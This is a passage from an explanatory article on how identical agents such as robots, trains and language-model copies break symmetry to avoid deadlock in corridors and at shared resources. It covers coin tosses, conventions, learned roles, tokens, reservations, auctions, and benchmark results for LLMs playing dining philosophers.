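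The remedy is for each agent to consider only the shortest joint plans and, among these, to prefer one that starts with its own move. Bolander and colleagues call such agents optimally eager. They always succeed if the task is solvable and every agent can see everything, including the others' destinations, because they all agree on how many moves remain and every move reduces that number by one. On the ring, once one agent steps clockwise, the clockwise plan is the shorter one, so the other agent follows that plan too.

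In the three-cell corridor, optimally eager robots have no tie to break because the only five-move plan begins with the round robot, so the square robot waits. A lazy robot and an eager one also get through if both consider only shortest plans, which means that only a pair of lazy robots gets stuck. The eager robot moves whenever a shortest plan starts with its own move. Otherwise, every shortest plan starts with the lazy robot, so the lazy robot has to move.

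### Why taking turns matters

The five-cell corridor is a harder test because it is symmetric. When only one agent may move at a time, two optimally eager agents advance to cells 2 and 4, where each has a shortest plan that starts with its own move into cell 3. The agent that gets there first ends up yielding, because every shortest plan from then on has it step into the recess. The other agent therefore waits for it to do so and then drives past.

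This works because something outside the agents decides which moves first, and the other sees that move before it acts. If both enter cell 3 at the same moment, they collide. By the symmetry proof, identical agents that act simultaneously must either collide or stop. Two eager agents then reach the outcome in the game where both go, just as two lazy agents reach the one where both yield. Real robots therefore have to notice each other's first move in time to yield.

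Guaranteeing success can also take a lot of computation. Finding a shortest joint plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases as the number of agents grows, and the agents may have to do it again after every move. Nebel and colleagues offer an alternative in which agents accept longer plans but remember every move made so far and never return to an earlier arrangement. These "conservative" eager agents also always succeed, but they can take extremely long. Fifteen agents that each need one step could pass through all 32,768 possible arrangements before they finish. Neither problem is serious for two agents in a corridor, because there are few possible arrangements.

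### When destinations are unknown

So far, each agent knew where the other was going. Nebel and colleagues also consider agents that know only that the other's destination is one of a few places. In the three-cell corridor, suppose the square robot is going to the right end, but the round robot knows only that it is going there or to the recess. The round robot is going to the middle, but the square robot knows only that it is going there or to the left end.

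The five-move plan no longer works, because the round robot might occupy the recess that the square robot wants. To find a plan that works, the square robot has to consider the situation from the round robot's point of view, which includes pretending not to know its own destination. Bolander and colleagues call this a perspective shift. It leads to the seven-move plan, in which the square robot goes into the recess first and the round robot drives to the left end. That is the only place where the round robot can be sure that it leaves both of the square robot's possible destinations free. The researchers also let a robot announce its arrival, for example by visibly powering down, so this version of the example includes a simple message.

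Uncertainty about destinations can bring the livelock back even for optimally eager agents. In one of Nebel and Mattmüller's examples, Lisa can only pull a lever to the left and Ralph can only pull it to the right. Either end would work, but each knows only that their own end does, so each sees the other's pull as a setback and reverses it. Bolander and colleagues proved that no choice of agent types avoids this problem altogether, since any group of two or more agents can fail on some solvable task.

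That result assumes policies that depend only on the current state. For path finding, Nebel and colleagues proved that optimally eager agents always succeed if they are also conservative, and that they then need at most a polynomial number of moves. Memory did not help identical agents that act simultaneously, but these agents take turns, and a record of past moves keeps them from undoing what they have already done.

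The agents in these proofs still make little use of what a move reveals. If Lisa pulls the lever to the left, Ralph could infer that the left end works, since she would otherwise have made the task harder. Bolander and colleagues suggest that a robot could similarly show that it has reached its destination by staying there. Nebel's *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty* takes up this gap for robots on a map. An agent that treats the other's movements as messages can misread them, since a robot that stands still may have arrived or may be waiting for the other to go first.

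## Roles, rules of the road and chance

Two robots that reach a doorway together can decide who goes first without communicating if each tosses a coin, going on heads and yielding on tails. Each round succeeds if the results differ, which has probability 1/2. If the robots toss again after every failure, they need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten is about one in a thousand. Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers escape deadlock in a similar way, and no deterministic program could guarantee their escape.

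### What a failed toss costs

After a failed toss, a philosopher loses only the time it takes to put down a chopstick. If two robots at a doorway both yield, they also lose only a moment before tossing again, but if both go, they have to brake and back off, or they collide. With a fair coin the two failures are equally likely, and in a third of encounters both robots go at least once before a toss succeeds.

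A coin weighted towards yielding makes these double starts rarer. Suppose each robot goes with probability *p*, a round in which both yield costs *w* seconds, and a round in which both go costs *c* seconds. After either failure the robots are back where they began, so the average time *D* that they lose before a toss succeeds satisfies

*D* = *p*²(*c* + *D*) + (1 − *p*)²(*w* + *D*)

and solving for *D* gives

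*D* = (*p*²*c* + (1 − *p*)²*w*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

The loss is smallest, at √(*wc*), when *p*/(1 − *p*) equals √(*w*/*c*). If waiting loses one second and a double start loses nine, each robot should go a quarter of the time.

| Probability of going | Average number of rounds | Encounters with a double start | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.0 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 1/4 | 2.7 | 14% | 3 seconds |
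| 1/10 | 5.6 | 5% | 5 seconds |

Robots that go one time in ten lose as much time as robots that toss a fair coin, but they spend nearly all of that time standing still. Two robots can start at once whenever *p* is above zero, and if *p* is zero, neither ever moves. Coin tossing therefore provides liveness, but safety requires another mechanism, such as a control barrier function.

Random delays can work better than a coin flip if the robots can see each other start. Each robot draws a delay between zero and two seconds, and a robot that sees the other start first stays put. If a robot needs 0.2 seconds to notice that the other has started, both start in 19% of encounters. With delays of up to five seconds, this falls to 8%, but the average wait before either robot moves rises from 0.7 to 1.7 seconds.

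The choice of probability matters more with more robots. If eight robots crowd around a doorway and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to enter, exactly one enters in only 3% of rounds. If each enters with probability 1/8, exactly one enters in 39% of rounds. But to choose that probability, every robot has to know how many others are competing.

In a corridor the robots also have to remember the result. Suppose A must make three moves to reach a recess. If both robots toss again at every step, the chance that three tosses in a row produce the same clear result is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or one in 32.

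### Why keeping right needs room for two

A convention makes the toss unnecessary. Under "keep right", each robot moves to its own right, and since they face opposite ways, they end up along opposite walls. Their situation stays symmetric throughout, but they still get past because neither needs the space the other occupies. "Keep left" works just as well if everybody follows it. Honma and colleagues' walkers made no wrong-way moves when sides were fixed in advance.

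In a corridor too narrow for two robots, a rule that gives both the same action fails for the reason given in the symmetry proof. One robot must have priority so that it goes and the other yields, and that priority must be based on a difference both can detect.

At a crossing, a rule can use the robots' positions to decide which one waits. If one robot comes from the south and another from the east, the robot from the south has the other on its right, so it waits under the rule "give way to the right". Chandra and colleagues include a right-hand rule among the representative methods in their survey. When both robots are on the same side of the wall at a doorway, left and right can also set the order, as with the controller that always let the left robot through first.

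The rule of giving way to the robot on the right does not cover a head-on meeting, because neither robot has the other on its right. It also fails when four robots arrive at a crossing from all four directions. Each then waits for the robot on its right, which is the circular wait in Coffman and colleagues' example of the four cars. With three robots, one has no robot on its right and can start.

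For head-on meetings in a known corridor, a designer can give priority to one direction of travel, such as eastbound. This works for any pair of robots that share a map, even if they are otherwise identical. But if eastbound robots keep coming, the westbound ones never get through. Setting priority by robot number instead removes the dependence on direction, but the robot with the highest number then always gives way.

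### Sharing the burden of yielding

At least one agent loses time in every such encounter, so a rule's fairness cannot be judged from one encounter. Chandra and colleagues propose the makespan ratio as one measure of fairness. It is the time an agent takes to reach its goal divided by the time the fastest agent takes. In the five-cell corridor, the agent that uses the recess needs six steps and the other needs five, so the ratio is 1.2 whether a coin toss or a fixed order decided which agent retreats.

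The difference appears when the same two robots meet repeatedly. At each meeting, the robot in the recess loses two steps and the other loses one. After 100 meetings under a fixed order, one robot has lost 200 steps and the other 100. With a coin toss, each would lose about 150, plus the steps lost in failed rounds. If they took turns, each would lose exactly 150, but they would have to agree on whose turn it is. If one of them miscounts one meeting, both will go at the next meeting, both will yield at the one after, and they will keep alternating this way.

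Splitting retreats evenly can also waste time. If the only recess is two cells behind A and six cells behind B, a retreat takes A six steps and B fourteen. The rule "whoever is nearer the recess retreats" then takes the pair fewer steps than taking turns, even though A does all the retreating in that corridor.

When robots queue at both ends of a corridor, sending them through in groups can be much faster than alternating one at a time. Suppose five robots wait at each end, the corridor takes five seconds to cross, and robots going the same way can follow each other one second apart. If the two ends alternate one robot at a time, the last robot gets through after 50 seconds. If all five from one end go first and then all five from the other, the last gets through after 18 seconds. Only one of the ten arrives later than it would have by alternating, at 14 seconds instead of 10. For cases like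 this, Chandra and colleagues use the flow rate, the number of agents divided by the width of the gap and the total time. For a gap one metre wide, grouping raises the flow rate from 0.2 to 0.56 robots per metre per second. With an endless stream of robots, the groups need a maximum size, or one end would wait forever.

Some delays matter more than others. The survey's system-level measure, social welfare, is the sum of the agents' results, each weighted by a private valuation. If A's time counts three times as much as B's, the total weighted delay is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 when A retreats into the recess and 3 × 1 + 2 = 5 when B does, so B should retreat. Maximising social welfare is unfair to B, which would retreat at every meeting as long as A's errands are more urgent. Since the valuations are private, neither robot can apply the rule without learning the other's valuation.

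### Agents that do not know the rule

A convention works less well when fewer agents follow it. Suppose 90% of agents keep right and the other 10% pick a side at random. Two agents who both follow the rule always pass, and any other pair blocks each other half the time, so blocking occurs in 9.5% of encounters. Agents with the opposite rule cause more blocking than agents with no rule. If the 10% always keep left, the figure rises to 18%, because a left-keeper blocks every right-keeper it meets.

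A random choice is a reasonable fallback. If two agents on the same side each toss a coin to decide whether to switch, half of the remaining conflicts clear in each round. After three rounds, fewer than 1.2% of the encounters in the first example remain unresolved.

A priority rule makes an agent that does not know the rule more dangerous. Such an agent may enter the passage at the same time as a robot that has priority, or it may wait for a robot that is supposed to yield, in which case both stand still. A careful designer would therefore have the robot with priority start only once it sees the other holding back, and have the yielding robot abandon the rule after waiting too long.

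Yielding to every stranger is sensible for a robot among people, who usually go through first when it waits. But two robots that treat each other as strangers will both wait, and a robot that yields to everybody may never get through a busy doorway.

### One policy or two

Engineers can let robots learn their roles by trial and error instead of writing a rule. Robots in training often share parameters, so they all run the same neural network and pool their experience. This speeds up learning but makes the robots identical agents. The alternative is to train a separate network for each robot, so that one can learn the role of yielding.

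*VMAS* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a task called Give Way. Two simulated agents start in front of each other's goals in a symmetric space, and one must use a small opening in the middle to let the other pass. The researchers tested four versions of Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard training method that shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how well things are going. They trained each version ten times, with 24 million interactions per run.

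| Method | What chooses the actions | What the critic sees in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | one shared policy, run separately by each agent | one agent's observation | failed |
| MAPPO | one shared policy, run separately by each agent | all observations | failed |
| HetIPPO | a separate policy for each agent | one agent's observation | solved |
| CPPO | one central controller for both agents | all observations | solved |

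MAPPO's agents each ran the same policy on their own, and they failed even though training used a full view of the situation. CPPO also has only one network, but that network receives both observations and returns both actions in a fixed order. An agent's place in that order identifies it, so the controller can always send the first agent into the opening.

The shared policies did have a source of chance, because this training method samples each action from a probability distribution. But the networks had no memory, so they sampled again at every step and could not keep a role assigned by chance. The robots that toss again on each move towards the recess have the same problem.

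### A shared policy that learned to yield

A year later, some of the same researchers found that a shared policy could learn the task after all. In this 2023 study by Bettini and colleagues, two identical robots had to swap ends of a corridor one robot wide, with two robot-sized recesses in the centre. The shared policy needed about 300 training iterations of 200 episodes each, or 60,000 attempts, compared with about 20 iterations, or 4,000 attempts, for separate policies.

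The outcomes most likely differed because of what the robots could observe. In 2022, each agent that chose its own actions used only its own observation. In 2023, the robots continuously sent each other their positions and velocities, and the network used the differences between them. Subtracting the other robot's position from each robot's own gave one robot a positive number and the other a negative one. Their inputs were therefore no longer mirror images, and a single policy could give them different roles.

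Short training is a less likely explanation, since the shared policies of 2022 still failed after 400 iterations. But the 2023 study also used a different kind of network, and the exact contents of each observation in the 2022 study are left to its code repository. Together, the two studies do not prove that the exchange of data made the difference, but they do show that the 2022 failures are not enough to conclude that a shared policy cannot solve Give Way.

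The learned roles were fragile. According to Bettini and colleagues, position alone could not determine a robot's role because the layout is symmetric. A robot to the left of the centre might be about to enter the passage or might have just come out of it, and only its velocity distinguishes the two cases. In simulation, adding random errors to the observations made the shared policy fail almost at once. The separate policies also got worse but still completed the task about 20% of the time at high noise levels.

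This sensitivity is why the real robots kept swapping roles, and why only five of their ten runs with the shared policy finished within a minute. In simulation, every run had finished within 15 seconds with either shared or separate policies. Separate policies did as well on the real robots as in simulation. A policy that stored its role might have coped better, but the study did not test one.

Engineers can also keep a single network and give it each robot's number as an extra input. Bettini and colleagues describe this as the most common way to make robots that share a policy behave differently. They cite earlier work which found that performance drops as the number of roles grows, and that network size is not the cause. Two robots in a corridor need only two roles, so this is a weak objection to using the method there.

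Separate policies have a drawback that cannot appear in an experiment with only two robots. Suppose a warehouse copies the two trained policies onto ten robots, five that yield and five that go. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 consist of two robots with the same policy, so 44% of pairings are tied again. Ten different policies would avoid exact copies, but they would have to learn how to divide the roles in all 45 pairings. If each robot instead has a different number from one to ten, any pair can settle who goes first by comparing their numbers. Separate policies also place the delay on the same robot every time, because the one that learned to yield always does so.

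### When the robots differ physically

Physical differences between robots help a shared policy only if they show up in what the robots observe. Bettini and colleagues demonstrated this with a heavy and a light robot on a line. The team earned a reward for the top speed of its fastest member and a penalty for energy use, so the heavy robot should have stayed still. At the start, the shared policy made both push equally hard. The light one gained speed faster, and from then on the policy could distinguish them by speed. When observations were noisy, it sometimes confused them and set the heavy robot moving.

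In another of their tests, a rod joined a large robot to a small one, and the pair had to get through a wall with one large and one small gap. The robots got through with separate policies but never with the shared one, because nothing in their observations depended on their own size.

*CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) includes a version of Give Way with robots of different sizes. Only the smaller robot fits into the central chamber, so only one assignment of roles works and there is no tie to break. Separate policies trained with IPPO still did better than a shared one. In this simulator, an agent's reading of a nearby object depends partly on the object's size, so the shared policy had at least some indication of which robot it was steering.

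However, separate policies trained with MAPPO failed. Pshenitsyn and colleagues suspect that the input was too large and varied for the central critic. That may be right, but CPPO also had a central critic and solved the original Give Way in 2022. Their result shows that separate policies make different roles possible but don't guarantee that agents will learn them.

### Learning to take different roles

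Training can fail to find the roles because each robot's best action depends on the other's. Suppose B usually goes, so A should yield. If A tries yielding when B happens to try it too, both get stuck. A training method that penalizes both robots equally then discourages A from yielding, although A made the right choice.

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, divide the blame among agents by estimating how well the team would have done if only some of them had tried the new action while the rest behaved as usual. In one example, the joint attempt scores 5 points below expectation. The first agent's action alone would have scored 5 above, and the second's alone 5 below. Ordinary training assigns −5 to both agents. The new method can assign +2.5 to the first and −7.5 to the second, which still adds up to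 −5. Applied to the corridor, it would encourage A to keep yielding and B to resume going.

Dividing the penalty between the robots helps only if they can respond differently. If both run the same policy and take the same action on the same observation, their scores adjust the same parameters in the same way. Only the sum of the scores then affects the update, and the method keeps that sum at −5 however it divides the penalty.

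Recent work on Give Way often avoids the problem of ties from the start. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) turned off parameter sharing for this task on the grounds that the task requires asymmetric roles. Success under those conditions does not show that identical policies can break a tie. Their study addresses how agents discover a manoeuvre that at first looks like a mistake.

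In Son and colleagues' version of Give Way, agents gain points for each bit of distance they move towards their goals and lose points for moving away. An agent that retreats recovers the lost points when it covers the distance again, and each agent also gets a bonus for every step it spends at its goal. But an agent that has never seen the benefit of retreating has little reason to try it. Son and colleagues add a reward for reaching states that are far, in travel time, from those the agent has already visited in the episode. Their method lets this reward influence training only where it does not threaten the team's progress on the task. They report better results than standard methods across three groups of tasks, one of which includes Give Way.

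One detail of Son and colleagues' comparison supports the view that Give Way needs distinct roles. DiCO, one of the rival methods, lets the designer set how differently the agents behave, with zero meaning identical behaviour. Son and colleagues tried eight settings from 0 to 10 and kept the one that performed best on average. They chose 1.0 for Give Way, ten times the value they chose for two tasks in which four agents move a load together. But they also chose 1.0 for a task in which four agents turn a rod, so a need for varied behaviour is not unique to narrow passages.

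The same study includes a corridor that two agents can use at once. Four agents start at each end and have to change sides. Agents that headed straight for their goals collided more often and brought the team to a standstill. An extra reward for novelty worked well with a fixed weight of 0.1 but worse with weights of 0.02 and 1, so a fixed weight needs careful tuning. The researchers mention no need to switch off parameter sharing in this task. That fits the idea behind keeping right, since agents that can pass side by side do not need different roles. Training can produce a habit like keeping right without anyone programming it, as it did in a group of four-legged robots.

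## Communication: settling the order before acting

Messages alone cannot break a tie between identical robots, because both send the same words at the same moment. If both send "I'll go first" and their shared rule is to yield when the other wants to go first, both yield. More rounds of messages don't help, because the robots are still identical after each one.

Messages help when the agents already differ, because they let both agents base their decision on the same difference, such as a robot number, an arrival time or a random draw.

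Sharing a measurement also removes disagreements about it. In the earlier example, where A was one centimetre closer to the middle of the corridor, the robots disagreed about which was closer in about 43% of encounters. If they exchange their measurements and both use the average, they always agree. They will both be wrong about which is closer in about 24% of encounters, but this hardly matters, since either robot can go first.

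This works only if both measurements arrive. If one gets lost, the robots again decide from different data. Confirmations reduce the risk but can't remove it, because whichever robot sends the last message never learns whether it arrived. A safe scheme therefore lets a robot enter only after it has received permission. Suppose their numbers make B yield. B sends "go ahead" and stays put from then on, and A enters once it receives the message. If the message gets lost, both robots wait until B resends it, but they don't collide.

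### The token on a single-track line

Railways have used tokens to give this kind of permission since the 19th century. A token is an object, such as a staff, metal tablet or key, marked with the name of one stretch of single track. A driver may enter that stretch only with its token. Drivers at opposite ends can't both hold the token, so only one of them may enter.

With only one token, a train sometimes has to wait even though the line is empty, because the token is at the other end. In 1876, the chairman of the London and South Western Railway blamed this for slow journeys between Exeter and Plymouth, where a man on horseback had to fetch the token.

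Electric token machines solve that problem. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Two trains in the same section at Aylesbury* (2008) describes a line with four of them, one at each end and two at sidings in between. They work as follows:

1. The train crew asks a signaller for a token.
2. The signallers for the two ends operate their release controls at the same time, which unlocks all the machines.
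3. Somebody takes a token from one machine. This locks all four, so no second token can come out.
4. Once the train is clear of the single line, the crew puts the token into the nearest machine, and the signallers can release another.

Britain still has such lines, and RSSB's *Electric token block regulations* (2022) sets out the signallers' duties on them.

The Aylesbury incident happened even though the machines worked as designed. On 27 August 2007, a shunter asked for a token so that a locomotive could run along the single line to the other end of its train. The signaller asked the shunter to wait, and a controller then decided that a passenger train should go first. When the signallers gave the release for the passenger train, the needle on the shunter's machine moved too. The shunter took this as permission for the locomotive and removed a token.

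The locomotive moved onto the single line. The shunter put the token back while it was still there, and in several phone calls nobody mentioned where the locomotive was. The signallers could now release a token for the passenger train. Its driver came round a curve, saw the locomotive and stopped about 500 metres away.

The incident shows two weaknesses of the scheme. The release did not indicate which train it was for, and the machines tracked tokens rather than trains, so a returned token guaranteed a clear line only if nobody returned it early.

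Copies of the permission are another risk. When two trains follow each other in the same direction, the first can run on a paper ticket while the second carries the token. The first driver must see the token before leaving with a ticket. *Serious operating irregularity at Romney Sands, 28 August 2019* (2019) describes a failure of this system on a small railway in Kent. A trainee stationmaster, on the second day of training for the system, wrote out a ticket without having the token, and the driver accepted it. Another train was already coming the other way, and the two stopped 316 metres apart.

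The railway now keeps blank tickets in a box that opens only with a key attached to the tablet. The investigators compared the incident to a collision near Abermule in Wales that killed 17 people in 1921, after a train left with the tablet for the wrong section and nobody checked it.

For robots, a token can be a piece of data, which is easier to copy than a metal tablet. If a robot deletes the token immediately after sending it and the message is lost, no robot can enter. If the sender keeps the token until it receives a confirmation, two robots may hold it at once. A robot that breaks down while holding the token also closes the passage, even if it never went in.

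Some path planners use a token to settle who plans next. *Dense Multi-Agent Navigation Using Voronoi Cells and Congestion Metric-based Replanning* (Arul and Manocha, 2022) summarizes such methods and describes the token as a block of memory that holds every agent's current path and passes from agent to agent. Only the agent holding the token may change its path, so each agent plans with the others' chosen paths available. But agents that plan one after another can still fail, because one agent's path may block another's only route.

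Tokens also don't determine where the waiting agent should stand. In the five-cell corridor, A and B start inside the passage, so a single token for the whole passage doesn't help. If A receives it, B is still in the cell A needs to reach. Suppose one token covers cells 1 and 2 and another covers cells 4 and 5. A holds one, B holds the other, and each needs the other's token, so they are in a circular wait again.

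Railways avoid this by putting a passing loop between two sections, where trains can give up one token before they take the next. Cell 3 and its recess form such a loop. But A has to be in the recess before B enters cell 3, and the two tokens don't determine which agent goes in first.

### Reserving a passage in one direction

A reservation settles the order before either robot enters, and it can let several robots through at once. In Arul and Manocha's method, the designers list every narrow passage on the map in a database that all the robots can reach. Each entry records whether the passage is reserved, in which direction, and from when until when. A robot consults the database when it comes within a set distance of the entrance:

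- If the passage is free, the robot reserves it in its own direction. It estimates its arrival time from its distance and average speed, and its exit time from the length of the passage.
- If another robot has reserved it in the same direction, the robot may follow and extend the reservation.
- If the reservation is for the opposite direction, the robot treats the entrance as blocked and plans a different route.

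Two identical robots can send their requests at the same moment, but the database breaks the tie by processing one request before the other. It has to check the entry and reserve the passage in a single step. If the robots read the entry first and write to it later, both can find the passage free before either has reserved it.

Arul and Manocha tested the method in simulation with 5 to 60 robots crossing maps from opposite sides. No robot deadlocked in any of the 12 settings. In the two most crowded settings on one map, two of 40 robots and four of 60 collided. Paths were 2% to 21% longer than when each robot followed its own plan, but following their own plans led to collisions in nearly every setting.

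It is unclear how much of this success came from the reservations, because the robots also continually chose less crowded paths, and the tests did not separate the two effects. The maps also had several passages, so a robot that found one reserved could take another. With only one corridor, the robot would have no other route and would need a place to wait.

The method depends on a stable connection to a central server, and Arul and Manocha note that network delays could make it less effective. It also depends on an accurate estimate of the exit time. Suppose a robot reserves a 20-metre corridor for 20 seconds, expecting to drive at one metre per second, but has to drive at half that speed. When the reservation ends, the robot is only halfway through, and another robot can reserve the corridor and enter from the other end. As in the Aylesbury failure, the record shows the passage as free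 while a robot is still inside.

A designer could instead end the reservation only when the robot reports that it has left the corridor. But then a robot that breaks down or loses its connection keeps the corridor closed. The designer also has to limit how often robots can extend a reservation, so that robots waiting at the other end get a turn.

### Bidding for priority

An auction can account for how urgent each robot's errand is, unlike a database that serves the earliest request. Chandra and colleagues' 2023 controller uses an auction for exact ties. In an auction, each robot sends a bid, an auctioneer compares the bids, and the highest bidder goes first. The robots can do without an auctioneer if each receives all the bids and applies the same rule.

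In the five-cell corridor, going first saves a robot one step. Suppose a step is worth 3 units to A and 1 unit to B. If each robot bids that amount, A wins and goes first, and B, which loses less from the delay, waits.

Whether robots with different owners will bid honestly depends on what the winner pays:

- If bids are free, every robot bids the maximum and the tie returns.
- If the winner pays its own bid, A does best to bid just above what it expects from B, so it is guessing about B's expectations again.
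- If the winner pays the losing bid, honesty is the best policy. A pays 1 for something worth 3. B could win by bidding 4, but it would then pay 3 for something worth 1.

The robots would lose their incentive to bid honestly if the payment went to the one that yields, even though that seems fair. B's bid would determine its own compensation, so B would gain by bidding 2.9 instead of 1. A company that owns all the robots can program them to bid honestly, so it needs no payments and the auction becomes a simple comparison of how urgent their errands are.

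An auction requires every bid to arrive and the robots to share a measure of urgency. If the robots have different owners, it also requires money or credits that the robots can use again later. Identical robots on equally urgent errands make equal bids, so a robot number or a random draw has to break the tie. Like a token, a winning bid only settles who goes first, so the loser still needs a plan for getting out of the way.

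### Why independent draws clash

Chance can settle the order, as the coin tosses showed, but two robots that toss separately often get incompatible results. Messages help with this only if they carry information about the tosses. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, using a corridor one agent wide with one side cell, much like the five-cell corridor.

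They trained neural networks to imitate two example solutions, one in which the first agent uses the side cell and one in which the second agent does. The solutions share exactly one state where the agents can still choose between them, and in that state each agent must either go or wait. As in the doorway game, their choices are compatible only if exactly one goes.

In three existing methods, LC-MAPF, MAGAT+ and HMAGAT, the agents exchange messages and then each draws its own action at random from the probabilities its network has computed. If A goes with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, their choices are compatible with probability

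*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Each agent goes in one of the two example solutions and waits in the other, so a network that imitates them perfectly sets both probabilities to 1/2. The formula then gives 1/2 as well. Messages can change *p* and *q*, but after the last message each agent still draws its action independently of the other's. Better training doesn't help, because the networks have already learned the correct probabilities. In the examples, B's action can always be inferred from A's, which is one bit of information, and drawing the actions separately discards it.

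These agents fail because they imitate two opposite conventions at once, not because of the symmetry between identical agents. They can tell which end of the corridor they are at, since one learns to drive right and the other left. If the researchers had trained them on only one of the two solutions, they could have learned a convention such as "the agent going right goes first". For a single corridor, a designer could remove one of the examples, but this is much harder with a large set of expert solutions, in which many encounters have several good outcomes.

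The new method, Decentralized Master-Mind or DMM, lets the agents coordinate their random choices before they act. At every time step, they do the following:

1. Each agent starts with a random tentative intention, in the form of a score for each possible move and for waiting.
2. It sends this intention to nearby agents, together with a learned message.
3. Its network reads the intentions it has received and computes new probabilities, from which the agent draws a "vote" for one action.
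4. The agent shifts its intention a quarter of the way towards that vote.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, it takes the action with the highest score.

The random starting intentions make the agents differ, and the rounds of messages spread this difference until the agents settle on compatible roles. Vyaltsev and colleagues trained each method five times and drew 1,000 pairs of actions from each trained network at the undecided state.

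| Method | Compatible choices |
|---|---|
| Messages, then independent draws (three methods) | about 50% |
| DMM, 2 rounds | 83.7% |
| DMM, 4 rounds | 94.8% |
| DMM, 8 rounds | 99.6% |
| DMM, 12 rounds | 99.9% |

DMM was trained with only four rounds, but the same networks improved when they ran for more. With 12 rounds, one solution came up in 53% of draws and the other in 47%, so the agents had not just adopted a fixed convention.

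Besides having extra rounds, the agents have to learn to use each other's intentions. During training, the researchers replaced most of the agents' votes with the correct action from the example, so that the intentions carried useful information. When they phased this help out completely, compatible choices fell to 50.1%, probably because the intentions were then mostly noise and the networks learned to ignore them.

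For two agents in one corridor, the ranking method of Patil and colleagues is simpler, because it takes a single exchange of random numbers. DMM is more useful where many agents meet in places that a go-or-yield rule doesn't cover. With a separate program that blocks collisions, it solved 1,598 of 1,600 standard path-finding tasks, more than any other method in the comparison. But in those runs all the agents started from blank intentions and always voted for the action their network rated highest, so chance played no part. The agents' different positions and the priorities assigned by the collision program were probably enough to break most ties.

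The corridor test covers a single decision rather than a whole passage, and DMM doesn't guarantee safety. In 3% of draws with four rounds, both agents chose to go, which would be a collision. The program that blocks such moves needs to know where all the agents are, so the complete system in the larger tests was no longer decentralized.

### Language models as dining philosophers

Language models can exchange messages in ordinary words and were not trained for this task. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari had five copies of the same model play the dining philosophers, with forks in place of chopsticks. At each of up to 30 time steps, every copy chose to take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no copy has two, even though a copy could still put one down. It also counts runs in which the philosophers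 don't all finish their meals in time.

The models were released in 2025. The table shows how often they deadlocked without messages when all five acted at once (with the 95% confidence interval) and when they acted one after another.

| Model | Runs | Deadlock, acting at once | Interval | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 60% |
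| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0% |
| Random choices | 30 | 13% | 5–30% | 0% |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of the models, and GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from random play. Still, random choices produced the fewest deadlocks. Five copies of a model tend to reason alike and reach for the same side, which random agents rarely do. But random play is not a good way to share forks, since GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all ate more per time step despite their deadlocks.

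Claude Opus 4.5 often got stuck even when the philosophers took turns, mainly because it waited too much. Waiting made up about 36% of its actions in failed runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in successful runs. This behavior resembles that of the lazy planners in Nebel and colleagues' work, which each leave the next move to another agent.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often.

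| Condition | Deadlocks | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, standard instructions | 27 of 30 | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 26 of 30 | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0 of 20 | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 1 of 20 | 0.53 |
| Told to reason about the others | 1 of 20 | 0.59 |
| Told to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0 of 20 | 0.28 |
| Ordering rule | 0 of 20 | 0.73 |

With one round of messages, the deadlock rate was 86.7%, compared with 90% without messages. One round didn't help Llama 4 Maverick either: it deadlocked in 28 of 30 runs with one round and 23 of 30 without messages. With three rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked in 20 runs, although this result is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%.

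Hasan and BusiReddyGari argue that one round is too short for the agents to agree on different roles. After one round, each philosopher knows what the others first intended, but not how they will react to learning this. The wording of the prompts suggests another reason. According to the study, the philosophers exchange messages before acting, but the one-round prompt asks for a message and an action in the same reply. If the experiment ran that way, the philosophers reached for their first fork before reading any messages.

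The copies of the model differed in two ways, and their messages could spread those differences. Each copy had its own name, and language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the copies don't all write the same thing. Chance probably also explains why telling the model to reason about its neighbours brought deadlocks down to 5%. Philosophers who all reasoned identically would all reach for a fork or all wait. The prompt also included advice to wait if everybody was likely to grab at once, so the result reflects that advice as well as the reasoning.

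The ordering rule needed no messages. Philosophers with even numbers took the right fork first, and those with odd numbers took the left. Of all the conditions for this model, the rule produced the most meals but the least equal distribution of them. Similarly, a fixed order of priority in a corridor always delays the same robot.

### A test of newer models

The same researchers later tested newer models from four of the same companies. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) let five philosophers act one at a time, five times each, in an order shuffled every round. The philosophers couldn't send messages. Each model played 30 times.

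| Model | Deadlock | Meals per run, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

These figures can't show whether models have improved since *DPBench*, because the runs were shorter, the available actions were different, and there was no random baseline. GPT-5.4's 53% is therefore not evidence that it coordinates worse than GPT-5.2. Companies have since released stronger models than any of these.

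Lehmann and Rabin's proof also covers philosophers who act one after another, which makes the deadlocks between agents that take turns less surprising.
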